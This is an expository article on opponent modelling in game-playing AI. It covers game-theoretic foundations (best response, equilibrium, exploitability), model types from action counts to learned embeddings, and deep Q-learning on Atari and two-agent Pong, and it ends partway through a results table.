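# Opponent Modelling and Strategic Reasoning in Game-Playing AI

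## Games, best responses and exploitability

Opponent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence that predicts what other players will do. A program that models its opponent uses a record of the play so far to predict, for example, the opponent's next move, general style, or goal. The name comes from early work on competitive games such as chess. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) explains that many researchers still use it for any agent whose behaviour a program tries to predict, including partners.

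Strategic reasoning is the wider problem of choosing well when the result also depends on what others choose. It does not always require a model of the other players. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, point out that the earlier superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an unbeatable strategy, rather than to find a particular opponent's weaknesses. A few ideas from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, explain why this approach can work and where it stops working.

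### Players, actions, payoffs and information

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every way the game can end. Rock-paper-scissors has two players with three actions each, and the payoffs are +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. It is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess and two-player poker. In a general-sum game, the players' interests may partly agree and partly conflict, as they do in most negotiations.

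Games also differ in what the players know. Both chess players see the whole board, so chess has perfect information. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so poker has imperfect information. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes a player's situation in such a game as an information state, the set of all histories that the player cannot tell apart. In poker, an information state groups all the deals that differ only in the opponent's private cards. Rock-paper-scissors also has imperfect information, because each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) illustrates that chess would have imperfect information if some squares were invisible to one side, or if both sides moved at the same time.

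A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play paper" is a strategy, and so is "play each action a third of the time". In games with imperfect information, the rule can depend only on the information state, because players cannot act on cards they have not seen. Players often need to randomise to play these games optimally, whereas a two-player zero-sum game with perfect information always has an optimal strategy that is deterministic.

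Reinforcement learning, the method behind many of the programs in this field, has its own words for the same things. An agent (the player) acts in an environment (the game). At each step it observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is its strategy. The value of a policy from a given starting state, in the definition that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives, is the expected sum of the rewards that follow:

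V = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ]

E denotes the average over everything random, including the agent's own choices. The agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy to increase this sum. "The best policy" has a clear meaning when there is only one agent, but with two, the reward also depends on the other agent's policy, which the first does not control and usually does not know.

### The best reply to a known opponent

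Suppose for a moment that the other player's strategy is known and will not change. Write u(s, t) for the average payoff to the first player when that player uses strategy s and the opponent uses t. A best response to t is a strategy that earns the most against it:

BR(t) = argmaxₛ u(s, t)

If a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, the best response is to play paper every time. Paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Against any fixed strategy, at least one best response is deterministic, so a player doesn't need to mix moves.

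Fixing the opponent's strategy also turns the game into an ordinary single-agent environment, with the opponent's moves as one more source of chance. An agent can then find a best response with standard reinforcement learning. But a real opponent may change strategy. If it notices that the agent keeps playing paper and switches to scissors, the agent goes from winning an average of 0.25 a round to losing 1 a round.

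### Equilibrium, value and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. For two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂, the pair (s, t) is an equilibrium if

u₁(s, t) ≥ u₁(s′, t) for every s′, and u₂(s, t) ≥ u₂(s, t′) for every t′.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action a third of the time. Every action earns 0 on average against that strategy, so neither player can gain by changing.

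A different starting point is to prepare for the worst. Schmid gives a chess example. One move wins a pawn whatever the opponent replies. Another wins a rook against nearly every reply, but there is one reply that costs the queen. A player who reasons from the worst case takes the pawn. Applied to whole strategies, this means choosing s so that the lowest payoff any opponent could inflict is as high as possible. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in a two-player zero-sum game

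v = maxₛ minₜ u(s, t) = minₜ maxₛ u(s, t)

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent picks the most damaging response. On the right, the opponent commits first. By the minimax theorem, the order makes no difference, so a player who may randomise loses nothing by revealing the strategy, as long as the next move stays hidden. The number v is the minimax value of the game, which is 0 for rock-paper-scissors.

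Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that standard. It is the gap between the value of the game and what the strategy earns against its worst possible opponent, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it:

exploitability(s) = v − minₜ u(s, t)

The rock-paper-scissors strategies then compare as follows.

| Strategy | Payoff against rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | Payoff against its worst opponent | Exploitability |
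|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best response to the rock-heavy player is four times as exploitable as the rock-heavy player.

Exploitability is a demanding measure, and it can disagree with match results. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a common reinforcement learning method on Leduc poker, a very small version of poker. The agent lost 0.72 a game against a strategy close to equilibrium. A perfect adversary would have won 4.78 from it, summed over the two seats, slightly more than the 4.74 such an adversary would win from a player acting at random. Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones. A strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has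 the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because the worst result for both is a loss.

Exploitability is also hard to compute, because finding an exact best response means searching the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. It is infeasible for no-limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶⁰. For no-limit hold'em, researchers instead train an adversary against a strategy and measure how much it wins. The result is only a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability, so it cannot prove that the strategy is safe.

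### Why an equilibrium player needs no model

In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium and worst-case reasoning lead to the same strategies. Let (s, t) be an equilibrium, and let a be the payoff that s earns against its worst opponent. Since t is a best response to s, and the opponent's gain is the first player's loss, t is such a worst opponent, so u(s, t) = a. If some other strategy s′ had a better worst case, b > a, it would earn at least b against t, and the first player would gain by switching to it. Nobody can gain by switching in an equilibrium, so no such s′ exists, and s has the best worst case available, which is the value v.

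An equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least v on average against any opponent, even one who has read the program's code. A program can compute such a strategy in advance from the rules alone. If the rules favour one seat, the players can alternate seats to cancel the advantage. It also does not matter which equilibrium the program finds, because if (s₁, t₁) and (s₂, t₂) are both equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game, then so are the crossed pairs (s₁, t₂) and (s₂, t₁), and all four pairs have the same value.

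What the strategy does not promise is to win. Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors ties on average with everyone, including someone who plays rock every time. Brown and Sandholm argue that this matters less in complicated games, where an opponent has difficulty even holding an equilibrium strategy to a tie, and where the opponent's mistakes can cost money without any effort to provoke them. Some mistakes do go unpunished, though. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, write the most that an equilibrium player can be giving up against a fixed opponent t as

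maxₛ u(s, t) − v

For the rock-heavy opponent this is the whole 0.25 a round.

### Where the guarantee ends

That argument depends on having two players with directly opposed interests. Two drivers choosing a side of the road do not have opposed interests. In the version that *Convention for One* (2026) takes from the philosopher David Lewis, each driver chooses left or right, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Both driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right. But equilibrium strategies are no longer interchangeable. If one driver follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, they collide even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy.

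Worst-case reasoning does not help here. The strategy with the best guarantee is to toss a coin, which earns 0.5 whatever the other driver does. If both drivers toss coins, that is also an equilibrium, but with half the payoff of the other two, so the game no longer has a single value. A driver arriving in a new country needs to know which side the other drivers use, and cannot work this out from the payoffs. *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) makes the general point that where a game has several incompatible equilibria, a player has to model the others to find out which actions fit the equilibrium they are playing.

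Adding a third player can cause similar problems even when the game stays zero-sum. In *Securing Equal Share*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a voting game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone receives 0. Otherwise the two in the majority receive 1/2 each and the third player loses 1. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. A player who follows the first equilibrium loses 1 every round against two opponents who follow the second. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case average loss to 0.5, and no strategy does better. The game treats all three players alike, so a fair share would be 0, but no strategy chosen in advance can guarantee it.

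Ge and colleagues also studied when a learner can achieve an equal share in symmetric games of this kind. They proved that, in the worst case, the opponents must all use the same strategy and be limited in how they adapt, and the learner must model them. The learner cannot impose the two conditions on its opponents.

With three players, two can also team up against the third. In the Lemonade Stand Game, three sellers choose among twelve sites around an island, and each wants to be as far from the others as possible. The three payoffs add up to 24, so an equal share is 8. According to *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012), two sellers who coordinate their positions can expect 9 each against a third who picks sites at random, leaving the third with 6.

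Finding an equilibrium also becomes harder. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium can be found in time polynomial in the size of the game. For general-sum games, or games with more players, the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known polynomial-time method. But computation is not the main obstacle, because the drivers can quickly compute all their equilibria and still crash if they choose different ones.

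### Playing safe, or predicting and responding

A program can play safe by computing a strategy with low exploitability and using it against everyone, or it can predict what the others will do and respond to the prediction. The second option assumes that the opponent's strategy can be exploited and that a better estimate of it will produce better play. Nashed and Zilberstein find this assumption at the core of every approach to opponent modelling in adversarial games. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the assumption holds and the program gains 0.25 a round for as long as the opponent stays the same, but it risks losing 1 a round. Much of the research on exploiting weak opponents looks for compromises between safe play and exploitation.

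Predicting the opponent is optional in two-player zero-sum games, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff without it. In driving, predicting what other road users will do is most of the problem. Games with several competing players generally offer no such guarantee, but a fixed strategy can still do well in them. In 2019, Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker without adapting to their habits.

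## How an agent models another player

An opponent model can predict another player's moves, style, goals or beliefs. A program can then compute a best response to the prediction or pick a prepared counter-strategy, though doing so without becoming exploitable is a separate problem. The main kinds of model differ in the information they require beforehand and in what makes them fail.

| Kind of model | What goes in | What comes out | What breaks it |
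|---|---|---|---|
| Action frequencies | Past actions, sorted by situation | Probability of each next action | The opponent changes, or reacts to something the program does not record |
| Bayesian inference over types | Past actions and a list of candidate strategies | Probability of each candidate | No candidate resembles the opponent |
| Goal and plan recognition | Past actions and a description of possible plans | A goal and the likely steps towards it | The opponent plans badly, or hides its goal |
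| Recursive reasoning | Past actions, the payoffs and an assumed depth of reasoning | The opponent's next action | The opponent reasons at a different depth, or not at all |
| Learned embeddings | Observations from many games | A list of numbers that summarises the opponent | The opponent is unlike those in training |

### Counting actions

The simplest model of an opponent is a count of its past moves. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player assumes the opponent will keep choosing moves with the same frequencies as before, and plays a best response. If an opponent has thrown rock ten times and paper and scissors five times each, the program treats it like the rock-heavy player in the earlier example and plays paper.

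A single tally of an opponent's moves misses any pattern in their order. If the opponent alternates between rock and paper, the tally shows half rock and half paper. The best response to that mix is paper, which wins every other round and ties the rest. If the program kept a separate tally of what the opponent plays after each throw, it would win every round.

However, separate tallies need more data. A round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes, so a program that conditions on the last four rounds needs 9⁴ = 6,561 tallies, and most of them are still empty after a few hundred rounds. Albrecht and Stone describe several remedies. Some programs keep tallies for many subsets of the recent history and use the subset that gives the most definite prediction. Others use counts from similar situations, or give recent actions more weight so that the model adapts when the opponent changes.

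### Inferring a type

A program can learn faster if it starts with a list of complete strategies that the opponent might be using, which researchers call types. An expert can write them, or the program can keep them from earlier opponents. Each type gets a prior probability, which the program updates by Bayes' rule as it observes actions:

P(type | actions) = P(actions | type) · P(type) / Σ P(actions | type′) · P(type′)

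The sum runs over every type on the list. Suppose there are two. The rock-heavy type plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, the uniform type plays each a third of the time, and both have a prior of one half. The opponent now throws rock twice. The probability of that is 0.5² = 0.25 for the rock-heavy type and (1/3)² ≈ 0.111 for the uniform type. The equal priors cancel, which leaves

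P(rock-heavy | two rocks) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.111) ≈ 0.69

To predict the next throw, the program averages the two types' probabilities of rock, weighted by how likely each type is, which gives 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.33 ≈ 0.45. Paper is the best response and earns an average of about 0.17 a round if the opponent is one of the two types. A plain tally would have given rock a probability of 1 after two throws.

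The program's predictions depend on which types are on its list. Suppose the opponent always plays rock. Each rock multiplies the odds in favour of the rock-heavy type by 1.5, so after ten rocks the program gives that type a probability of 0.98. But it still gives rock only about a 50% chance on the next move, and it can't tell from these probabilities that both types are wrong. However, Albrecht and Stone cite a program for a pursuit game that played well without the other agents' true types on its list, as long as the list contained similar ones.

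The program is also slow to detect a change of strategy. After twenty rocks in a row, the opponent would have to throw paper or scissors 29 times before the program assigned a higher probability to the uniform type.

### Poker and the cards nobody shows

In poker, a program often never learns what the opponent was holding. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, treated the opponent's whole strategy, β, as the unknown type. If a hand ends in a showdown, the players reveal their cards, and the program can multiply together the probabilities that β gives to the opponent's actions with those cards. If someone folds, the opponent's cards stay hidden, and the program has to add up this product for every holding D that the opponent could have had:

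P(folded hand | β) ∝ Σ_D Πᵢ β(bᵢ | D, hᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the opponent's i-th action and hᵢ is the public record before it.

Very different poker strategies can look alike when hands end in folds. One opponent might raise with the better half of its hands and fold the rest, while another raises with a random half. A player who folds to every raise never sees the opponent's cards, so it gets nearly the same record from both. The player has to pay to call to tell them apart.

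Southey and colleagues tested the method on Leduc poker and two-player limit Texas hold'em. The program drew 1,000 strategies from its prior before each match, then reweighted them over 200 hands. In Leduc, which has only six cards, the prior treated each information state independently. This approach would fail in Texas hold'em because a player almost never meets the same situation twice. For that game, an expert reduced a strategy to ten parameters, such as how often each player bluffs.

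In Leduc, the Bayesian programs clearly won more than Vexbot, a leading program that modelled opponents by frequencies. Within twenty hands, one of the 1,000 strategies usually dominated their estimate of how the opponent played. In Texas hold'em the two approaches did about equally well. The tests favoured the Bayesian programs, because the opponents were drawn from the programs' own prior and never changed strategy.

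Vexbot's weakness shows why a prior is useful. It could conclude that its opponent always had a winning hand, which is impossible. It then folded, so it never saw the cards that would have corrected the mistake.

### Recognising goals and plans

Goal recognition infers what an opponent wants from its actions, whereas tallies and types predict actions without inferring a goal. If a player walks past a nearby object towards a distant one, the distant one is the more likely goal, because the route would be wasteful for anyone who wanted the nearer object. In Bayesian terms, the goal replaces the type, and P(actions | goal) is high when the actions lie on an efficient route to the goal.

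Some programs infer a player's goal by comparing the player's actions with a plan library, a list of goals and the steps that lead to each. Others run a planner for every possible goal and compare its plans with what the player did. This removes the need for a library but takes much more computation. Inferring the goal correctly lets a program predict many moves ahead, including moves in places where it has not yet seen the player act.

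These methods assume that the player plans well. Nashed and Zilberstein point out that this assumption suits opponent modelling poorly, because opponent modelling looks for opponents who do not play optimally. Most methods also assume that the player does not know anyone is watching. A player who does know can mislead the observer by starting towards the wrong object.

### Reasoning about the opponent's reasoning

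An opponent may be modelling the program in turn. Level-k reasoning handles this by assigning players to levels. A level-0 player follows some simple habit, and a player at each higher level best-responds to the level below. If level 0 is the rock-heavy player, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again.

Deeper reasoning is not always better. The level-2 player, who plays scissors, beats the level-1 player every round but loses an average of 0.25 a round to the level-0 player. The aim is to reason exactly one level above the opponent, which requires estimating the opponent's level.

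Interactive POMDPs extend the idea to long games with hidden information. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes a single agent that cannot see the full state of the world and keeps a probability for each possible state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) adds the other agents' beliefs, abilities and preferences to what the agent is uncertain about. In robot soccer, for example, a player would hold probabilities for where the ball is and where an opponent believes it is.

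The computation required rises quickly. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reports that, in one solution method, the number of dimensions in such a belief grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) represented the beliefs at each level by random samples, which eased the growth in possible beliefs but not in possible plans.

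A version that needs less computation, k-ToM, is practical for short repeated games. ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) describes a 0-ToM agent, which tracks only how likely the opponent is to choose each of two actions. After every round, the agent shifts its estimate in proportion to the prediction error, and by more when it is less certain. If it assumes that the opponent never changes, this update rule reduces to fictitious play.

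A 1-ToM agent assumes that it faces a 0-ToM agent. It works out what that agent has learned about it so far, and therefore what the agent will do next. It also has to estimate how quickly the opponent learns and how randomly it acts. From level 2 upwards, the agent does not know which lower level κ it faces, so it keeps a probability λ for each. *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, a study that uses the same model, gives an update that amounts to

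λ(κ) ← λ(κ) · p(κ) / Σ λ(κ′) · p(κ′)

where p(κ) is the probability that a level-κ opponent would have taken the action just observed. This is the type inference of the rock-paper-scissors example, with levels of reasoning as the types. It has the same weakness, because a k-ToM agent gives no probability to an opponent at its own level or above.

Devaine and colleagues had 29 people play repeated games against these agents and excluded three of the people from the analysis. Half the games looked like hide-and-seek against another person and half looked like a choice between two slot machines, but the choices and feedback were the same. People beat the more sophisticated agents when they thought they were playing a person, and lost to them when they thought they were gambling. A program can also use this kind of inference to cooperate. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory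 of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built an agent that cooperates with agents it infers are like itself.

### Learned embeddings

Types, plan libraries and levels all require someone to decide in advance what matters about an opponent. In the mid-2010s, researchers began to leave that decision to neural networks. The network compresses observations of a player into an embedding, a short list of numbers, and learns during training which features to keep.

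*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) presents DRON, a system that combines two networks. One takes the state of the game as input, and the other takes statistics about the opponent, such as how often it has made each kind of move. Together they estimate the future reward of each action. In one version, several "expert" networks each make an estimate, and the opponent's statistics determine how much weight each estimate gets.

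He et al. tested DRON on a small soccer game against an opponent that randomly chose an attacking or defensive script before each game. A standard network that treated the opponent as part of the environment averaged 0.616 points a game, and the version of DRON with experts averaged 0.675. Most of the difference came from games against the attacking script, where the standard network averaged 0.811, DRON about 0.87 and a network trained only against that script 0.897. Specialising was risky, since a network trained only against the defensive script averaged −0.272 against the attacking one.

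DRON models the opponent implicitly, because its network does not have to predict what the opponent will do. He and colleagues also trained the mixture-of-experts version to predict the opponent's action or type, but it did no better. They still expected explicit prediction to suit games with hidden information, where it is clearer what a player needs to know.

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network, ToMnet, only to predict players' behaviour. A "character" module encodes a player's past episodes, a "mental state" module encodes the current episode so far, and a third module combines the two embeddings to predict what the player will do next. ToMnet trains on many different players, so it learns what players generally tend to do and how to adjust quickly to a new one. On simple random players, its predictions came close to exact Bayesian inference,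 although the researchers had not programmed Bayes' rule into it.

In a harder test, ToMnet learned from 120 trained agents moving through small mazes and then predicted the behaviour of 120 new ones. It sorted one group into two kinds that the researchers had not known about, those that followed walls on the left and those that followed walls on the right. It also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether children understand false beliefs. When objects swapped places out of an agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would act on the old layout. But ToMnet only observed, with a full view of the maze, and each agent was alone there. The experiments did not test whether its predictions help a player win. *ToMCAT* (2025) later adapted the design to agents that model their teammates.

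A player in a game usually sees much less than ToMnet did. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) proposed *local information agent modelling* in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In this method, one network (the encoder) turns the agent's own observations and actions into an embedding. During training, a second network (the decoder) has to reconstruct what the other player saw and did from this embedding. At play time the agent discards the decoder, so it no longer needs the other player's data.

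In one test game, each of two agents must go to the landmark of its own colour but can see only its partner's colour. The agent using the encoder worked out its own colour with over 90% accuracy after ten steps by sending messages and watching how its partner reacted. In all three test games, its scores were closer to those of an agent with full access to the other players' data than to those of an agent with no explicit model. The other players used one of the same ten fixed strategies as in training. The method also depends on the other player's actions affecting what the agent sees; otherwise, it learns only an average over the possible players.

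### How accurate a model has to be

Good predictions matter only if they improve play, and Nashed and Zilberstein found that too few studies measure whether they do. In *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, Goodman and Lucas (2020) measured this in Ground War, a simple real-time war game, by giving two planning methods opponent models with known amounts of error. The first method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), grows a tree of future moves and estimates the value of each from simulated continuations. The second, rolling-horizon evolution, makes random changes to a plan and keeps those that improve it. Both had only 50 iterations per decision.

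The real opponent was a script that attacked only when it outnumbered the defenders ten to one. Goodman and Lucas varied this ratio from 1 to 10 in the agent's model of the opponent. Evolutionary search benefited from the model only when the ratio was 9 or 10, and at lower ratios it did better by assuming that the opponent would never move. Tree search benefited from every version of the model, including the inaccurate ones.

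Fixed models did worse in a tournament against a wider range of opponents. Evolution won 57.0% of its games on average with no model and at most 53.9% with a scripted one. Tree search won 53.4% with no model, 51.3% to 51.9% with a scripted one, and 54.5% when it grew a second tree for the opponent, in effect assuming that the opponent plans the same way. Goodman and Lucas suspected that scripted models hurt evolution more because it commits to longer plans, but cutting the plans to a single action removed only part of the difference.

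### When modelling pays

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) tried to separate the reasons why an opponent model helps. In their game, two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid and can see only a few cells around them, so it is useful to know where the opponent is going. One map has five pieces of food close together, and the other has seven spread out behind walls.

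Nobody can directly observe where an opponent intends to go, so Petran and Edelkamp used hindsight labels. After each game, a program goes backwards through the record and labels every step with the place where the opponent next found food, or with its final position if it found no more. The program then blurs each label so a near miss counts as a smaller error than a distant one. A transformer network learns from these labels to turn the agent's recent observations into a heatmap, which gives each cell a probability of being the opponent's destination.

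The agent receives the heatmap as an extra layer in its view of the grid. Petran and Edelkamp had to train the heatmap network beforehand on games between scripted players, because without this training its early output was noise and the agent learned to ignore it permanently. The baseline was the same agent without the heatmap.

Both agents trained against a script that goes for the nearest food. When they learned from rewards one step at a time, the baseline often failed, but the agent with the heatmap never collapsed. On the spread-out map with the wider view, all three of the baseline's training runs ended at 37% to 46% of an equal share of the food. When the agents learned from three steps at a time, both trained properly, and on that map the agent with the heatmap collected 95% to 99.9% of an equal share, compared with 77% to 88% for the baseline.

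The heatmap could have helped by making training more stable, or by showing the agent during play where the opponent was heading. To separate the two effects, Petran and Edelkamp set the trained agent's heatmap to zero. Any advantage that remained had to come from training. The table shows the agent's lead over the baseline in pieces of food per game.

| Map and view | Learning | Opponent | Lead | Lead when blindfolded |
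|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out, narrow | Three-step | Training script | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Spread out, wide | Three-step | Training script | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Spread out, wide | Three-step | New food-seeker | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Spread out, narrow | Three-step | Tracker | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Spread out, wide | One-step | Training script | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Dense, narrow | One-step | Training script | +0.57 | +0.53 |

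With three-step learning, blanking the heatmap eliminated the agent's lead over the baseline in five of the six combinations of opponent and view on the spread-out map, so the agent had been using the predictions. With one-step learning, the agent kept much of its lead, and nearly all of it on the dense map with a narrow view, where the model had mostly helped the agent to train. Some of the drop in performance may occur simply because a blank heatmap is unfamiliar to an agent that has always had a filled one. The heatmap also summarises past observations that the baseline never receives, so the stability may come from this extra history rather than from predicting goals.

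The advantage vanished under two conditions. One was playing against the tracker in the table, which sees the whole map and races to whatever food is nearest to the agent. An ordinary food-seeker's destination gives the agent new information, but the tracker's depends on the agent's own position, which the agent already knows. With three-step learning, the lead against the tracker was +0.12 with a narrow view and +0.02 with a wide one, both well within the variation between training runs.

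The other condition was plenty of food. On the dense map, losing one piece matters little because another is close by. Whenever the baseline trained successfully on this map, the lead was at most 0.23 pieces.

The smaller differences are uncertain because each setting had only three training runs. Part of the lead also came from the baseline's lack of information. Petran and Edelkamp also tried giving both agents a record of where the food and the opponent probably were. In games against the training script on the spread-out map, this cut the average lead over the baseline from 0.90 to 0.60 with a narrow view and from 0.96 to 0.04 with a wide view. With the wide view, knowing roughly where the opponent was helped almost as much as predicting where it was going.

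## Atari learning and opponents treated as part of the environment

A learning agent can also treat the other player as part of the environment instead of modelling it. Researchers have tested this approach most widely on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets a program play hundreds of these games, and proposed it as a test of general ability because the games differ so much. In most of them the player faces obstacles or waves of enemies, but a few, such as Pong and Boxing, have a single opponent controlled by the console.

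### From pixels to action values

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) to play seven Atari games from the screen image and the score. They shrank each frame to 84 × 84 grey pixels and gave the network the last four frames, because a single frame would not show which way a ball is moving.

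The network outputs one number for each available action. This number, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each reward is multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes acts at random so that it keeps trying other actions.

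If the estimates were perfect, they would satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next situation. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows. At first the network's estimates are wrong, so training uses the right-hand side of the equation as a target:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

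The training program then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, a; θ))². Suppose a Pong agent moves its paddle up and no point is scored, so r = 0. If the network values the best next action at 0.80 and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.792. If the network values the upward move at 0.50, training raises that estimate toward 0.792. Over many updates, the value of a point spreads back from the moment of scoring to the moves that led to it.

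The θ⁻ in the target stands for an older copy of the weights, called the target network. If the same weights produced both the estimate and the target, every update would also move the target. The 2015 version of DQN therefore freezes the copy and refreshes it only periodically.

DQN also keeps a replay memory. The 2013 version stored the last million frames of experience and trained on random batches of 32. Random batches help because consecutive frames are nearly identical, and because they mix old and new behaviour. Otherwise, an agent that currently mostly moves left would train mostly on what happens on the left. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely without the replay memory.

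### The first results

Mnih and colleagues' agent used the same network design and learning settings for all seven Atari games and beat an expert human on three of them. It averaged 20 points in Pong, where the maximum is 21 and the human scored −3. In Seaquest, a submarine game that requires longer planning, it averaged 1,705 against the human's 28,010. The human scores came from about two hours of play on each game.

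In 2015 the team published results on 49 games in *Nature*. To compare games with different scoring, they put each result on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%:

100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On this scale, the 2013 results are 232% in Pong and 6% in Seaquest. The 2015 agent outscored earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games and reached at least 75% of the human level on 29.

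### A scripted opponent

Pong's built-in opponent moves its paddle up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below it, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). This simple rule never changes, so Q-learning can look for a best response to this one program. It doesn't need to predict the opponent's moves separately because the rewards already reflect their consequences.

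The best response to a scripted opponent exploits the script's weaknesses. The agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. A program can also model the script explicitly. In *Memento 3* (2026), an agent writes a rulebook for Pong that covers how the ball and both paddles move, and revises the rulebook when its predictions fail. For DQN, an opponent model is more useful when the opponent varies, as in the soccer game where DRON faced two different scripts.

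### When the other player also learns

The simplest way to train two agents in one game is independent Q-learning, in which each agent has its own Q-network and treats the other as part of the environment. But the environment then changes as the other agent learns, so the same shot in the same situation may win a point early in training and lose one later. This non-stationarity removes the guarantee that Q-learning will settle on the right values, even in games small enough to list every value in a table.

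Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a replay memory makes the problem worse. An agent without one can gradually adjust as the other agent's play changes, but an agent with one keeps training on games against earlier versions of its opponent.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent has filled its memory with rounds against the rock-heavy player (50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors). That player now throws scissors 80% of the time and rock and paper 10% each. Paper averages 0.25 per round in the stored data but −0.70 against the new strategy.

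Foerster and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first is to weight each memory by how likely the other agent's action is now, compared with when the agent stored it:

weight = P(other agent's action now) / P(other agent's action then)

In the example, a stored rock gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, a stored paper 0.4 and a stored scissors 3.2. The weighted average for paper is then −0.70, which is correct. But an action that used to be rare and is now common gets a very large weight, so a few memories can dominate the estimate. The method also requires the other agent's exact probabilities, which are available to a researcher who trains both agents but not to a player facing a stranger.

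The second remedy adds a few numbers, called a "fingerprint", to the network's input to indicate when in training a memory was recorded. The network can then learn one set of values for early opponents and another for later ones. The fingerprint is, in effect, a very crude opponent model. Foerster and colleagues tested both remedies on battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with a separate learner controlling each unit on a team, and found that the remedies made replay usable.

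### Two learners in Pong

Stale memories do not always prevent learning. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained two independent DQNs to play Pong against each other, using the same settings as the 2015 single-player agent. Both learned to play reasonably well.

Tampuu and colleagues also varied the rewards. A player who missed the ball always received −1, and the player who scored received ρ, which ranged from +1 to −1. At ρ = 1 this is ordinary Pong, a zero-sum game. At ρ = −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball leaves play, so their interests are identical. Values in between give general-sum games. Each pair trained for 12.5 million steps and then played ten test games.

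| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

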